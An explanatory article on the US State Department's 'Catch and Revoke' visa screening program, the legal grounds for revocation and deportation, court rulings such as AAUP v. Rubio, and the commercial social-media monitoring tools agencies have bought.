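# AI-assisted social media monitoring by democratic governments and the US visa screening program

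## The US visa screening program and the law behind it

Catch and Revoke is the US State Department's name for an effort, begun in early 2025, to find foreign visa holders it considers ineligible and cancel their visas. It is the best-known example of a wider practice in which agencies in democratic countries buy software, some of it using artificial intelligence, to search what people post online. Under the US program, people can lose their visas over a post, and those already living in the United States can then be arrested and deported.

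Unnamed senior State Department officials described the effort to the news site Axios in March 2025. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* reported that it included "AI-assisted reviews" of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials were looking for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, particularly in posts made after the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. One official said a post could be grounds for revocation if it appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas". The article does not name a product or explain whether the AI would search, translate, rank or judge posts.

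The same officials told Axios about a check separate from the AI review. They had searched the records of 100,000 people in SEVIS, the government's database of foreign students and exchange visitors, back to October 2023 to see whether anyone had lost a visa after an arrest or a suspension from school. They found "literally zero visa revocations during the Biden administration," which one official took as evidence of a "blind eye attitude toward law enforcement." Axios does not describe this check as AI work, and it sounds like an ordinary search of government files.

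The official defended the use of AI by arguing that a department serious about national security would be negligent to ignore publicly available information. Abed Ayoub, who heads the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, told Axios that the government was "policing speech and using faulty technology." Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters on March 28 that the department would not discuss how it identified people because it was looking for more of them.

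### Visas, status and the grounds for removal

A visa is permission to travel to the border and ask to come in. Lawful status is the set of terms on which a person may stay, for instance as a student or a temporary worker. A person can have lawful status without a valid visa. A student whose visa expires halfway through a degree can normally stay and finish it, and needs a new visa only to return from a trip abroad. Permanent residents (green card holders) have lawful status but no student or work visa to lose.

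Canceling the visa of someone already in the country can affect them before they next try to enter, because the Immigration and Nationality Act, the main US immigration statute, makes a person deportable once the government has revoked their temporary visa. This provision is central to UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), in which the United Auto Workers and two other unions challenge the whole program as viewpoint discrimination, meaning government action against speech because of the opinion it expresses.

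Who may revoke a visa depends on the strength of the evidence. In a cable of March 25, 2025, *Enhanced Screening and Social Media Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2025), the State Department reminded consular officers, the embassy staff who issue visas, that they need an actual finding of ineligibility, except in drunk-driving cases, where suspicion is enough. The department's manual, which the unions quote, allows headquarters in Washington to make a "prudential revocation" when it suspects an ineligibility, or "in other situations where warranted." An ambiguous post that an officer abroad could not act on alone therefore goes to headquarters, which has wider discretion.

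The foreign-policy ground for deportation does not depend on a visa, so it also applies to green card holders. It applies when the secretary of state has reasonable ground to believe that a person's presence or activities would have potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences. Congress added some protection for speech, and a federal court explained its limits in *CITR v. Rubio* (2026). The government ordinarily may not exclude people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful inside the United States. But the secretary can override this by personally determining that admission would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest, and must then notify four congressional committees. The court described the test for deporting someone already in the country as much the same.

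The statute allows the government to remove people for lawful speech, and its safeguard is the secretary's own judgment plus a letter to Congress. Several lawsuits dispute whether the Constitution permits this. In August 2026 the court in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) agreed with the plaintiffs that the provisions behind the student visa cancellations and deportation cases are unconstitutional.

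Under a different ground, anyone who "endorses or espouses terrorist activity," or who persuades others to do so or to support a terrorist organization, is ineligible for a visa. In the March 25 cable, the department told officers that conduct showing a hostile attitude toward US citizens or culture, including the country's government, institutions and founding principles, might be evidence of this. That goes well beyond the statute's wording, since a person can despise American institutions without endorsing terrorism. The department required officers to refuse the visa for the time being and ask Washington for a security opinion, rather than decide such cases alone.

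The phrase about hostile attitudes comes from Executive Order 14161, which President Trump signed on January 20, 2025. It calls for vetting foreigners "to the maximum degree possible," including those already in the country, and ensuring that they do not "bear hostile attitudes" toward American citizens, culture or government. Executive Order 14188, issued on January 29, commits the government to using all legal tools against "unlawful anti-Semitic harassment and violence." It also calls for ways to familiarize universities with the security grounds so that they can monitor and report foreign students and staff. The word "unlawful" makes the order narrower than the accompanying White House fact sheet, in which Trump promised to cancel the student visas of "all Hamas sympathizers on college campuses."

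Only Congress can create a new ground for deportation, so an executive order cannot add one. Officials who wanted to act on a noncitizen's hostile attitude had to fit it under one of the grounds above or use the discretion that immigration law already gives them.

### From a post to an arrest

The unions describe the process in their complaint, relying largely on government officials' testimony in an earlier trial. First, analysts at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or staff at the State Department look through a person's public posts. At DHS, analysts in Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), did this work and wrote up each person in a Report of Analysis. DHS passed at least some of these reports to the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, where officials sometimes ran their own searches and sometimes worked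 from the report alone.

The State Department could then revoke the visa, Rubio could make a foreign-policy finding, or both. For green card holders, only the finding was available. After either step, the department notified DHS, which could send ICE agents to arrest the person, open a deportation case, and detain the person while the case was pending.

If AI is used in this sequence, it is most likely used at the start, to narrow millions of posts to a short list of people. The unions describe the later steps as decisions by officials.

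### How the screening spread

The government was already collecting visa applicants' account names before 2025. In March 2018, the State Department proposed adding social media questions to its immigrant visa form, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. WBUR (2025) reports that the reviews of applicants' accounts introduced in Trump's first term continued under President Biden. The 2025 changes affected how many people officers had to check and what they had to look for.

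The name Catch and Revoke comes from a cable of February 28, 2025, titled "Catch and Revoke: National Security Through Timely Processing of Visa Systems Messages," which a federal judge later quoted in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025). The title suggests an administrative subject, the prompt handling of alerts about people who already hold visas.

The March 25 cable dealt with applicants, specifically those seeking F, M and J visas (for academic students, vocational students and exchange visitors). It made a social media check mandatory for student applicants in any of three groups:

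- people whom the officer had reason to believe had openly advocated for a designated terrorist organization;
- people who had been in the United States on one of these visas between October 7, 2023 and August 31, 2024;
- people whose SEVIS record the government had terminated since October 7, 2023.

The middle group is defined by dates, regardless of conduct. Those dates cover the campus protests over the war in Gaza, but even a student who had never attended a protest had to go through the check.

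On May 27 the State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews while it prepared to expand screening. Three days later it began a pilot at Harvard. The new check applied to anyone traveling there for any purpose, including guest speakers and tourists, according to The Star's *Trump administration orders extra vetting of all visa applicants linked to Harvard* (2025). The department's stated reason was that Harvard had failed to keep its campus free of violence and antisemitism. It also told officers to consider whether a private social media account, or no online presence, might be "reflective of evasiveness."

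The State Department set the general rule on June 18 in *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025), a cable that immigration lawyers circulated in transcription. Officers must ask every F, M and J applicant, new or returning, to set all social media accounts to public, and must then review the applicant's "entire online presence." The department justified this partly on practical grounds, arguing that officers should be careful before issuing a visa because removing people from the country is slow, expensive and difficult.

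In the June cable, the department wanted the officer who had interviewed the applicant to do the searching, using search engines and whatever databases the post had, such as LexisNexis. It forbade managers to set production quotas. The cable does not mention AI. The AI claim made to Axios concerned people who already held visas, so it does not by itself show that the department used AI to screen applicants.

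An officer can also refuse a student visa over a post that meets no speech-related ground in the statute. Every student applicant has to convince the officer that they will do only what the visa allows, and the department told officers to weigh hostile posts and any history of political activism in deciding whether they were convinced. If the applicant passes that test and no other security ground applies, but they have expressed "hostile attitudes" toward the country, the officer is supposed to seek a foreign-policy finding from the secretary. In practice, this lets the government use the foreign-policy ground against speech that nothing else in the law covers.

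In August 2025 the department extended its screening from applicants to everyone with a visa. It told the Associated Press that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting," meaning repeated checks after the visa is issued. According to the tracking project's summary, officials review social media and criminal and immigration records from home countries, looking for overstays, crime, threats to public safety and terrorist activity. The unions argue that no staff could read so much by hand and that software must be doing it. The numbers make that a reasonable inference for social media, though they don't prove it, while checking for overstays needs only a database.

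On December 15, 2025, the State Department extended the review to H-1B skilled workers and their dependents, according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reports that the H-1B screening focused on people who had worked in fields such as misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation, which have little to do with Hamas. On March 30, 2026, the department added fiancés of US citizens, religious workers, some domestic workers and trainees, and crime victims and witnesses, according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026).

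Rubio then announced a visa ban in July 2026 for people with alleged links to "far-left terrorism," which the State Department says includes "economic sabotage." Sledge (2026) notes in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S* that the ban rests partly on the foreign-policy law that Rubio had used against the pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil. More than three weeks after the announcement, the department had not explained how it would decide who belonged to a group covered by the ban.

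In August 2026, a leaked memo showed that foreign journalists would be screened next. Asked about the memo, a spokesperson said in Reuters's *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026) that "online presence vetting" is used to establish whether applicants are eligible under US law. The department confirmed the change on September 18 in a further notice, the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). Since October 1, the review has covered foreign media representatives, Canadian and Mexican professionals who work in the United States under the North American trade agreement, and those professionals' dependents. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) notes that the department did not explain how officers would evaluate what they found.

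Meanwhile, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides on green cards and work permits, was building its own screening program, mostly for people already living in the country. It announced on April 9, 2025 that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants, and on August 19 it issued a policy on "anti-American" views. Officers treat both as negative factors in discretionary decisions, where they may turn down someone who meets all the formal requirements. The agency therefore does not have to prove a terrorism or foreign-policy ground to deny an application.

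USCIS reported only 12,502 social media checks for anti-American views in fiscal year 2025. But on February 11, 2026, the White House budget office approved a plan to collect five years of account names on immigration forms from an estimated 3.47 million people a year, including some US citizens sponsoring a relative. In March 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited by the UAW and its fellow plaintiffs, officers were to treat support for antisemitic or anti-American views as "overwhelmingly negative" under new green card guidance and training materials. One example in the materials was a post reading "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine," which doesn't mention Hamas or praise an attack.

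### What the revocation totals count

In January 2026 the State Department announced that it had revoked more than 100,000 visas since Trump took office, about 8,000 of them student visas. The match with the 100,000 student records in the Axios story is a coincidence. The revocation total is neither the output of an AI system nor a count of people punished for speech.

Some visa revocations were based on police records, but it is hard to say how many. The tracking project's account of the announcement links "encounters with U.S. law enforcement" to 2,500 "specialized" visas. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Developments following reactivations*, the same announcement attributed most of the revocations to such encounters. It also refers to earlier revocations based on simple matches with a police database. The label Catch and Revoke doesn't clarify the number, because its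 use has varied. Officials first described a search for Hamas supporters, but the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* applies the label to a reported total of thousands of student visas.

The mix of reasons for revoking visas probably changed over time. When a reporter asked in March 2025 whether all the student visas revoked so far were related to pro-Palestinian protests, Rubio replied that "there might be a few that are not." Speech is plainly the reason in the cases the department chose to publicize, such as those of six people who lost visas in October 2025 over comments on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In August 2026 the administration was preparing the largest action, revoking up to 200,000 business and tourist visas because the holders had applied for asylum, according to AP's *US set for largest mass visa revocation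 in history* (2026).

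## What court records show about how people were chosen, and what judges decided

The fullest account of how the government chose people comes from AAUP v. Rubio, a lawsuit that the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) filed in Boston in March 2025. Judge William G. Young tried the case without a jury that July, hearing 15 witnesses over nine days, including several officials who ran the process. Although the two sides disagreed about what the facts amounted to, Young later wrote that there was "but little dispute" over the facts themselves.

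The plaintiffs initially argued that Catch and Revoke used AI to flag speech critical of Israel, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025). The selection process described at trial began with lists of names, most of them from a website.

### Five thousand names

In early March 2025, the leaders of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) told its Office of Intelligence to look into campus protesters. The office has about 1,000 analysts, who traditionally study criminal networks. Its head, Peter Hatch, had held the job since 2019 and had never been asked to review protest activity. Someone in the DHS leadership, he could not recall who, told him to go through the names on Canary Mission, a website that anonymously profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The website listed more than 5,000 people. Hatch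 had not heard of it before that month.

HSI formed a "Tiger Team" for the job, its term for a group that works fast, with analysts borrowed from units that handled counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cybercrime and trade. Hatch testified that a small team might have needed six months to get through 5,000 names, and that he knew he would not get that long. Most of the names came from Canary Mission. Others came from the website of Betar US, a pro-Israel activist group, and from HSI's own leaders, who apparently got some of theirs from the office of Tom Homan, the White House "border czar."

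The analysts searched for signs of violence, incitement, obstruction or support for terrorist organizations. Nobody defined "support" for them. Hatch said that analysts look for indicators, anything from a statement backing a terrorist leader to a donation, and leave others to judge whether these amount to support.

The team wrote between 100 and 200 Reports of Analysis on protesters, covering less than 5% of the names on the list. The office produces 25,000 to 30,000 such reports in a normal year. It usually wrote a report on everyone it reviewed, but because this list was so long, Hatch understood that the team should write reports only on people who had taken part in protests.

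The reports then went to HSI's National Security Division, where Andre Watson signed letters referring people to the State Department. He had not written the letters in the five cases Young examined. The referrals went to John Armstrong, the most senior official in the department's consular bureau, who could revoke a visa himself or recommend a foreign-policy finding to Rubio. When Armstrong recommended the first two findings, he relied solely on what HSI had sent.

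Young called this review "essentially frictionless," because officials approved action in almost every case the analysts referred to them. In at least one case, an important source used to support Canary Mission's list was Canary Mission's own article about the person. Hatch said his analysts had worked in their usual way. The government's lawyers argued that making the reports public would compromise internal processes, but Young allowed redacted excerpts from five reports in open court, according to The Harvard Crimson.

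### Where AI appears in the trial record

Young's 161-page opinion does not mention AI. Neither does the detailed outline that opens AAUP's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025), which follows the selection process from the first instructions to the arrests. The plaintiffs had strong reason to mention AI there if the trial had produced good evidence of its use.

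This is fairly strong evidence that AI did not generate the main list of protesters. People chose the website, and HSI moved analysts from other work to get through the names. It is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used in the searches that followed. Analysts may well have used commercial software to find accounts and posts, and a witness could have mentioned such a tool without Young or the plaintiffs thinking it mattered.

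The trial also dealt mainly with one HSI operation. The "AI-assisted reviews" that officials described to Axios were a State Department effort, which could have run alongside the Tiger Team without appearing in the trial evidence.

The cable that gave Catch and Revoke its name does not settle the matter either. As Young describes it, the State Department told consular officers to use the government's law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders, including those inside the United States. An officer who caught someone misusing a visa "should generally revoke it." If the person was in the country, the officer had to send the revocation request to a special team in the department. Armstrong testified that the cable created no new legal authority and was meant to make officers more vigilant. It seems to have worked. A follow-up cable in May reported a rise in revocations, which Young describes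 both as a doubling and as a 150% increase over the same weeks of 2024.

### The case of Rümeysa Öztürk

In March 2024 Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, co-wrote an opinion article for the student newspaper. She and her co-authors wanted Tufts to disclose its investments and sell its holdings in companies with ties to Israel. They said Israel faced credible accusations of starving and killing Palestinian civilians. In February 2025 Canary Mission posted a profile of her that cited "anti-Israel activism."

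HSI analysts completed their report on Öztürk on March 17. They found no criminal history. They attached the Canary Mission profile, the article, and a news story about Tufts Students for Justice in Palestine, which the university had suspended over signs that showed weapons and called for a "student intifada." Öztürk's connection to that group was thin, since she belonged to a different organization, Graduate Students for Palestine, which had joined the suspended group in criticizing the university's response to student resolutions on Israel.

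Four days later, Watson signed a letter to the State Department suggesting that her activities and associations might create a hostile environment for Jewish students and indicate support for a terrorist organization. Young found the logic "somewhat hard to follow."

Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, reviewed the file the same day. He wrote in a memo to Armstrong that HSI had provided no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity, made public statements supporting a terrorist organization, or taken part in anything that led to the other group's suspension. Wilson concluded that the information did not establish any potential ground of ineligibility. He still recommended revoking her visa as a matter of discretion, and doing it "silently," meaning without telling her.

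Wilson's choice of the visa revocation provision made this easier. Unlike the foreign-policy ground, that provision has no protection for lawful speech, and using it required only Armstrong's signature.

Armstrong approved the revocation that day. He testified that he had "thought long and hard" about it and had written "actions, not words" in his notes. By actions he meant protesting Tufts's relationship with Israel and associating with certain groups. Young believed these were Armstrong's real reasons, but ruled that Armstrong had misunderstood the law, because the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution covers expressive conduct as well as words.

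On March 25, plainclothes agents, most of whom pulled up masks, arrested Öztürk on a street in Somerville, Massachusetts. They drove her to New Hampshire and Vermont, and the government flew her to a detention center in Louisiana the next day. Almost 24 hours passed before she could speak to a lawyer. When a reporter asked Rubio what she had done, he talked about people who vandalize universities, harass students and take over buildings. Nothing in her file connected her with any of those acts. A federal judge released her in May, and an immigration judge ended her removal case in January 2026 after finding that the government had not shown she was deportable.

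More accurate software would not have prevented this, because HSI had already found the right person and the right article. A State Department official correctly noted how little this proved, but the official who made the final decision had the discretion to revoke her visa anyway.

Young also examined the cases of three green card holders, Mahmoud Khalil, Yunseo Chung and Mohsen Mahdawi, and of Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University researcher on an exchange visa. Rubio made foreign-policy findings against all four. Agents arrested all of them except Chung, who obtained a court order first.

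### The arguments and the replies

Rubio usually answered free-speech objections by saying that nobody has a right to a visa. He argued that the government could revoke a person's visa if it learned something that would have led it to refuse them entry in the first place.

The challengers reply that people already living in the country have free-speech rights, whatever the government could have done at the border. Young agreed, but admitted that the question is complicated. Courts give the government great latitude in deciding whom to admit, and two of the Supreme Court decisions the government relied on concerned people seeking entry. Its best precedent on deportation was *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of former Communist Party members, a decision it has never overruled. Young considered the case different because Congress had specifically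 found that the party sought the violent overthrow of the government, but had made no such finding about campus protesters.

A later precedent may also help the government on appeal. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that when someone is already in the country in violation of immigration law, the government may deport them for the additional reason that it believes they belong to a group that supports terrorism. This precedent fits the 2025 cases poorly because, as Armstrong warned Rubio in his memos, DHS had identified no other ground for removing Khalil, Chung or Mahdawi.

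An official had made a simpler argument to Axios, that the posts are public. Young's ruling doesn't forbid analysts from reading public posts. The challengers object to the government searching for particular opinions and then punishing people who hold them, and public posts can still be protected speech. The government therefore has a much stronger case for looking at a threat of violence than for compiling a list of people who criticize Israel.

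The government also pointed to its wide discretion under the immigration statutes, which let the secretary of state revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion." The challengers answer that this discretion does not cover unconstitutional reasons. Young held that they would win even under the lenient standard the government proposed, which requires only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, because political speech alone is not a legitimate reason to expel someone. He was also struck by how new the practice was. In Khalil's case, the government could identify only four uses of the foreign-policy ground before 2025, all in the 1990s and none over speech inside the United States.

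Armstrong had told Rubio in his memos on Mahdawi and Khan Suri that courts might consider the two men's actions inseparable from protected speech and would probably examine the decisions closely.

The government's most basic defense was that it had no "ideological deportation policy," and every official who testified denied that one existed. This implied that the professors had frightened themselves, and a government lawyer quoted Kierkegaard's line that "anxiety is the dizziness of freedom" to one of them. As evidence of a policy, the plaintiffs pointed to the lists, officials' habit of describing pro-Palestinian protests as pro-Hamas, and repeated public promises of more arrests.

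Three professors with green cards described what they had given up. Megan Hyska of Northwestern did not publish an opinion article she had drafted. Nadje Al-Ali of Brown stopped attending protests and signing open letters, and dropped research projects. Bernhard Nickel of Harvard canceled a trip to see his terminally ill brother because he was afraid to leave the country.

The challengers argue that citizens suffer too. They say some lose the chance to hear and work with people who have stopped speaking out. UAW and its fellow unions also allege that other citizens censor themselves to avoid drawing attention to foreign relatives or colleagues. These harms are harder to challenge in court. Young had ruled earlier that AAUP and MESA could not sue over what their citizen members no longer heard, though he said he took the concern seriously.

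### The ruling and its limits

Young ruled for the plaintiffs on September 30, 2025. He partly accepted the government's denial, finding that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem never had an immediate intention to deport every pro-Palestinian noncitizen. In his view, they meant to make examples of a few people so that the rest would keep quiet. He held that this was viewpoint discrimination and violated the First Amendment. The court could review the policy even though nobody had written it down, since officials could otherwise escape review by keeping their speech codes unwritten.

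The judge also found a violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for their actions. In a 2021 memo, DHS had told immigration officers that a noncitizen's exercise of First Amendment rights should never be a factor in enforcement, and the agencies had abandoned that position without explanation. The judge rejected one claim, that the officials' threats were unlawful in themselves, because the threats had not specifically targeted the plaintiffs' members.

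The account of the selection process is solid because it rests mainly on testimony from officials whom Young considered honest professionals. He had to infer more about the secretaries' motives, relying on their public statements, the choice of lists and the manner of the arrests. Officials had held 12 to 20 meetings with the White House, mostly in March 2025, but the government claimed privilege over what was said there. Young wrote that by doing so, it gave up the chance to show that it was really targeting violence and harassment.

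The remedy was much narrower than the ruling. Young declared the policy unconstitutional on January 22, 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University that represented the plaintiffs. But he had refused to issue a broad injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* describes the protection he planned instead for noncitizens who belonged to AAUP or MESA when the groups sued. If the government changed such a person's immigration status, courts would presume the change was retaliation for the lawsuit. Young called this a "conclusive presumption," a confusing term because the government could overcome it by showing an appropriate reason for the change.

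This protection did not cover most foreign students, because they belonged to neither group. By March 2026, members had also temporarily lost it, because the appeals court had stayed the "sanction" part of the order while it considered the case.

Other judges have since ruled against related policies. The August 2026 decision in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* went further than Young's, which did not address whether the statutes themselves were constitutional. In July 2026, the court in *CITR v. Rubio* stayed a policy, first announced in May 2025, that researchers had challenged. Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* explains that the policy allows the government to refuse visas to or deport noncitizens who work on fact-checking, content moderation or online harms.

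### The lawsuit over AI surveillance

Unlike these cases, UAW v. State Department directly concerns whether the government may use AI to search for disfavored opinions. The United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers filed the suit in New York in October 2025. The unions allege that the State Department and DHS use AI and other automated tools to monitor what millions of people, mainly visa and green card holders, say online and to detect views the government dislikes. They want the court to end the program and stop the government from using the disfavored posts it has already collected.

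A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This requirement is a common obstacle in surveillance cases. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers feared that the government was intercepting their international communications. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was likely, and feeling inhibited by the fear of it was not a sufficient injury.

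Judge Young concluded that *Clapper* did not block the suit by AAUP and MESA because they were challenging arrests and deportations. Their noncitizen members belonged to the group the government was threatening, and officials had insisted that they had the right to deport people for the kinds of things the professors used to do. The unions can make a similar argument about enforcement, but it is harder to apply to the monitoring itself because the government will never contact most of the people whose posts it scans.

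The unions also say they have been harmed as organizations because members have deleted accounts, given up leadership posts and stayed away from union events, and some workers have decided not to join. Young held that AAUP could not sue on its own behalf merely because it had spent money helping frightened members, but that MESA could because it was losing members and conference papers, which were central to its work. The unions' loss of members and volunteers looks more like MESA's injury, which suggests that they could sue on their own behalf too.

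On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused the government's request to dismiss the case, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would make a valid case, so he did not find that the program exists as the unions describe it, or that it uses AI. The unions now have to prove their claims, and can seek documents and testimony from the government about which tools its analysts use.

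## What purchase records and official inventories show about the software

US agencies publish most of their contracts, so anyone can look up which monitoring tools the State Department and DHS have paid for. These tools are commercial programs that collect online posts, link accounts to people, and sort or score the results. The contracts don't show what analysts searched for, and the unions still have to prove that.

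### How a monitoring tool works

A tool first has to collect posts, which it can do by copying public pages, buying a data feed from a platform or reseller, or running a fresh search whenever an analyst enters a name. Coverage is a large part of what agencies pay for. In a 2022 purchasing document cited by UAW and the other unions, ICE wrote that ShadowDragon's SocialNet let it search more than 100 social networking sites. The agency called steady access to Facebook and Twitter "of the utmost importance."

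Next, analysts use the software to try to identify who wrote the posts. An analyst might start with a name, an email address or a phone number, and the tool searches for accounts that share it, or that share a username or a photo. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that inspects travelers at the border, uses a product called NexusXplore for this. According to *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in DHS's public list of its AI systems, the product helps CBP find additional accounts, phone numbers and email addresses for a person. When visa applicants list their account names on a form, the government has much less of this matching to do.

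The software then sorts what it has collected. The simplest method is a list of keywords, which is fast and cheap but can't distinguish a student who praises an attack from one who condemns it in similar words. Sentiment analysis estimates whether a post is positive or negative. Developers train topic classifiers on hand-labeled examples to put posts into categories such as protest or violence. Image recognition can pick out a flag or a logo even when the caption is harmless. ONYX, made by the Australian company Fivecast, combines several of these methods. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* reports that ONYX looks for "risky" phrases, tracks emotion over time, and lets users train it to spot particular logos.

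Some products turn these signals into a score or ranking. Fivecast advertises ONYX as a way to identify the level of risk associated with a person. Others continue monitoring after the first search. Babel Street's Babel X can search continuously for new material about someone, and Penlink's Tangles lets analysts add accounts to a watch list. The results then go to a person. At CBP, an officer or analyst is supposed to check each NexusXplore match and compare it with government records.

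A language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can summarize, translate or classify posts, so it could take over most of the sorting and some of the analyst's writing. It would add little to collection, which depends on access to the platforms. Its main advantage is that an analyst can describe the posts to look for in a sentence instead of building a keyword list or labeling thousands of examples. Switching the search from praise of Hamas to criticism of a US official would only require rewriting that sentence. The same sentence also works on posts in Turkish, Arabic or Spanish, though not necessarily equally well.

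Cost still limits how much such a model can read. Zignal Labs, another vendor, advertises that its platform analyzes more than 8 billion posts a day. At an assumed hundredth of a cent per post, having a language model read them all would cost $800,000 a day, while ICE is paying $5.7 million for five years of Zignal. It makes more sense to discard nearly all the posts with cheap filters and have the model read the rest. Checking a list of known people costs far less. At the same assumed price, reading 1,000 posts by each of the estimated 1.5 million foreign students in the United States would cost $150,000, so cost alone would not stop the government from doing it.

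Dataminr says on its website, quoted by 404 Media, that its platform uses more than 50 of its own language models and multimodal models, which handle other material such as images. It also uses generative AI to describe events and update the descriptions as they unfold. Both the State Department and DHS have bought Dataminr licenses, so language models very probably process some social media posts on their behalf, although summarizing a breaking event is a different task from judging a student's opinions.

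### What the agencies bought

Most of the dates and amounts below come from the unions' complaint, which took them from the federal spending database. The descriptions of what the software does are mainly vendors' claims, and an agency may not use every function a vendor advertises.

| Tool | Buyer, award date and amount | Advertised or stated function |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowDragon SocialNet | State Department, May 2025, $48,500; ICE, September 2025, $90,354 | Searches and analyzes data from social networks, chat rooms and forums |
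| Babel X | State Department, September 2021, amount not given | Searches social media, message boards and the dark web, and keeps looking for new material |
| Fivecast ONYX | ICE, September 2023, $4.2 million; Transportation Security Administration, August 2024, $1.3 million; CBP, January and September 2025, $77,868 and $215,541 | Tracks sentiment and emotion; flags phrases, logos and objects as signs of risk |
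| Skopenow | State Department, September 2021, $513,251; ICE, August 2024, $19,500 | Compiles a report on one person, using keywords and behavior seen in images |
| Dataminr | State Department, September 2025, $2.8 million; DHS, May 2025, $656,249 | Follows events in social media and news; searches for people, places and things |
| Cobwebs and Tangles (Penlink) | ICE, September 2023, $3.3 million, and September 2025, $2.3 million | Tries to identify faces, rates sentiment, watches chosen accounts |
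| NexusXplore | CBP, December 2025, $194,757 | Translates text and recognizes objects and images |
| Zignal Labs | ICE, September 2025, $5.7 million over five years | Analyzes billions of posts a day and supplies "curated detection feeds" |

Zignal is the largest purchase in the table and one of the few with a second source. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) takes the $5.7 million figure from procurement records and reports that ICE bought the licenses through the reseller Carahsoft. According to HigherGov, which tracks government purchasing, ICE had forecast a cost of $2 million to $5 million and listed Zignal as a new requirement with no existing contract.

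Homeland Security Investigations, whose analysts wrote the reports on campus protesters, holds the Zignal license. But the purchase came about six months after agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, so this contract can't explain how the government found her or the other people whose cases Judge Young examined.

Some of the other contracts predate Catch and Revoke. The State Department bought Babel X and Skopenow in 2021, and ICE bought ONYX and Cobwebs in 2023, all under President Biden. Analysts may therefore have had these tools when the program began, but the agencies did not buy them for it. A former Biden administration official told NBC News that the Trump administration was using social media surveillance tools in a way "different from what the previous administration intended" (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*).

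The State Department's licenses would be consistent with the "AI-assisted reviews" that officials described to Axios, but a license proves only that the department had access to the software. To connect a tool with a particular visa revocation, the unions would need something like a search log or testimony from the person who ran the searches.

The awards in the table total about $21 million over several years, which is small compared with overall spending. DHS spent a record $425 million on surveillance technology of all kinds in a single year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* (2025). A cheap contract can still allow wide searches, because a vendor that has already collected the data can sell access to many customers. But ICE's $19,500 Skopenow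 contract looks more like a subscription for a few investigators than a system for scanning millions of people.

CBP told 404 Media in April 2025 that neither ONYX nor Dataminr "is used for vetting or travel application processing." But its 2023 contract documents listed vetting among the purposes of both products, and CBP did not explain the difference. It may have dropped that use, or "vetting" in the documents may have meant checks on people other than applicants. Also in April 2025, NBC News reported that two CBP centers, one for targeting and one for vetting, managed some of the tools DHS was using to search foreign students' social media for grounds to revoke their visas. The unions cite that report, but it does not establish which products the centers used.

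It is also unclear whether agencies still use Babel X. The State Department's contract had an option to run until September 2026, so the department no longer has a contract unless it arranged a replacement. DHS had bought Babel products since at least 2017. By the time of the unions' May 2026 complaint, DHS no longer publicly listed an active contract but still included Babel among its deployed AI tools.

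In June 2026, FedScoop reported that ICE planned to spend up to $1 million over three years to renew its contract with Whooster, which combines access to around 100 social media sites with arrest and phone data. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* that a new ICE contract with Hootsuite covers AI-powered monitoring, image recognition and analysis of older posts. Companies commonly use Hootsuite to manage their own accounts and see what people say about them, so it might be as useful to ICE's press office as to its investigators.

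### ICE's search for contractors

In October 2025, ICE asked companies how they would provide staff to read the results. ICE wanted at least 12 people in Williston, Vermont, and 16 in Santa Ana, California, where the office is open 24 hours a day, according to its draft description of the job, *Performance Work Statement* (2025). It would also pay up to $1.1 million a year for additional databases and search tools. The unions note that ICE also asked companies how they would use AI.

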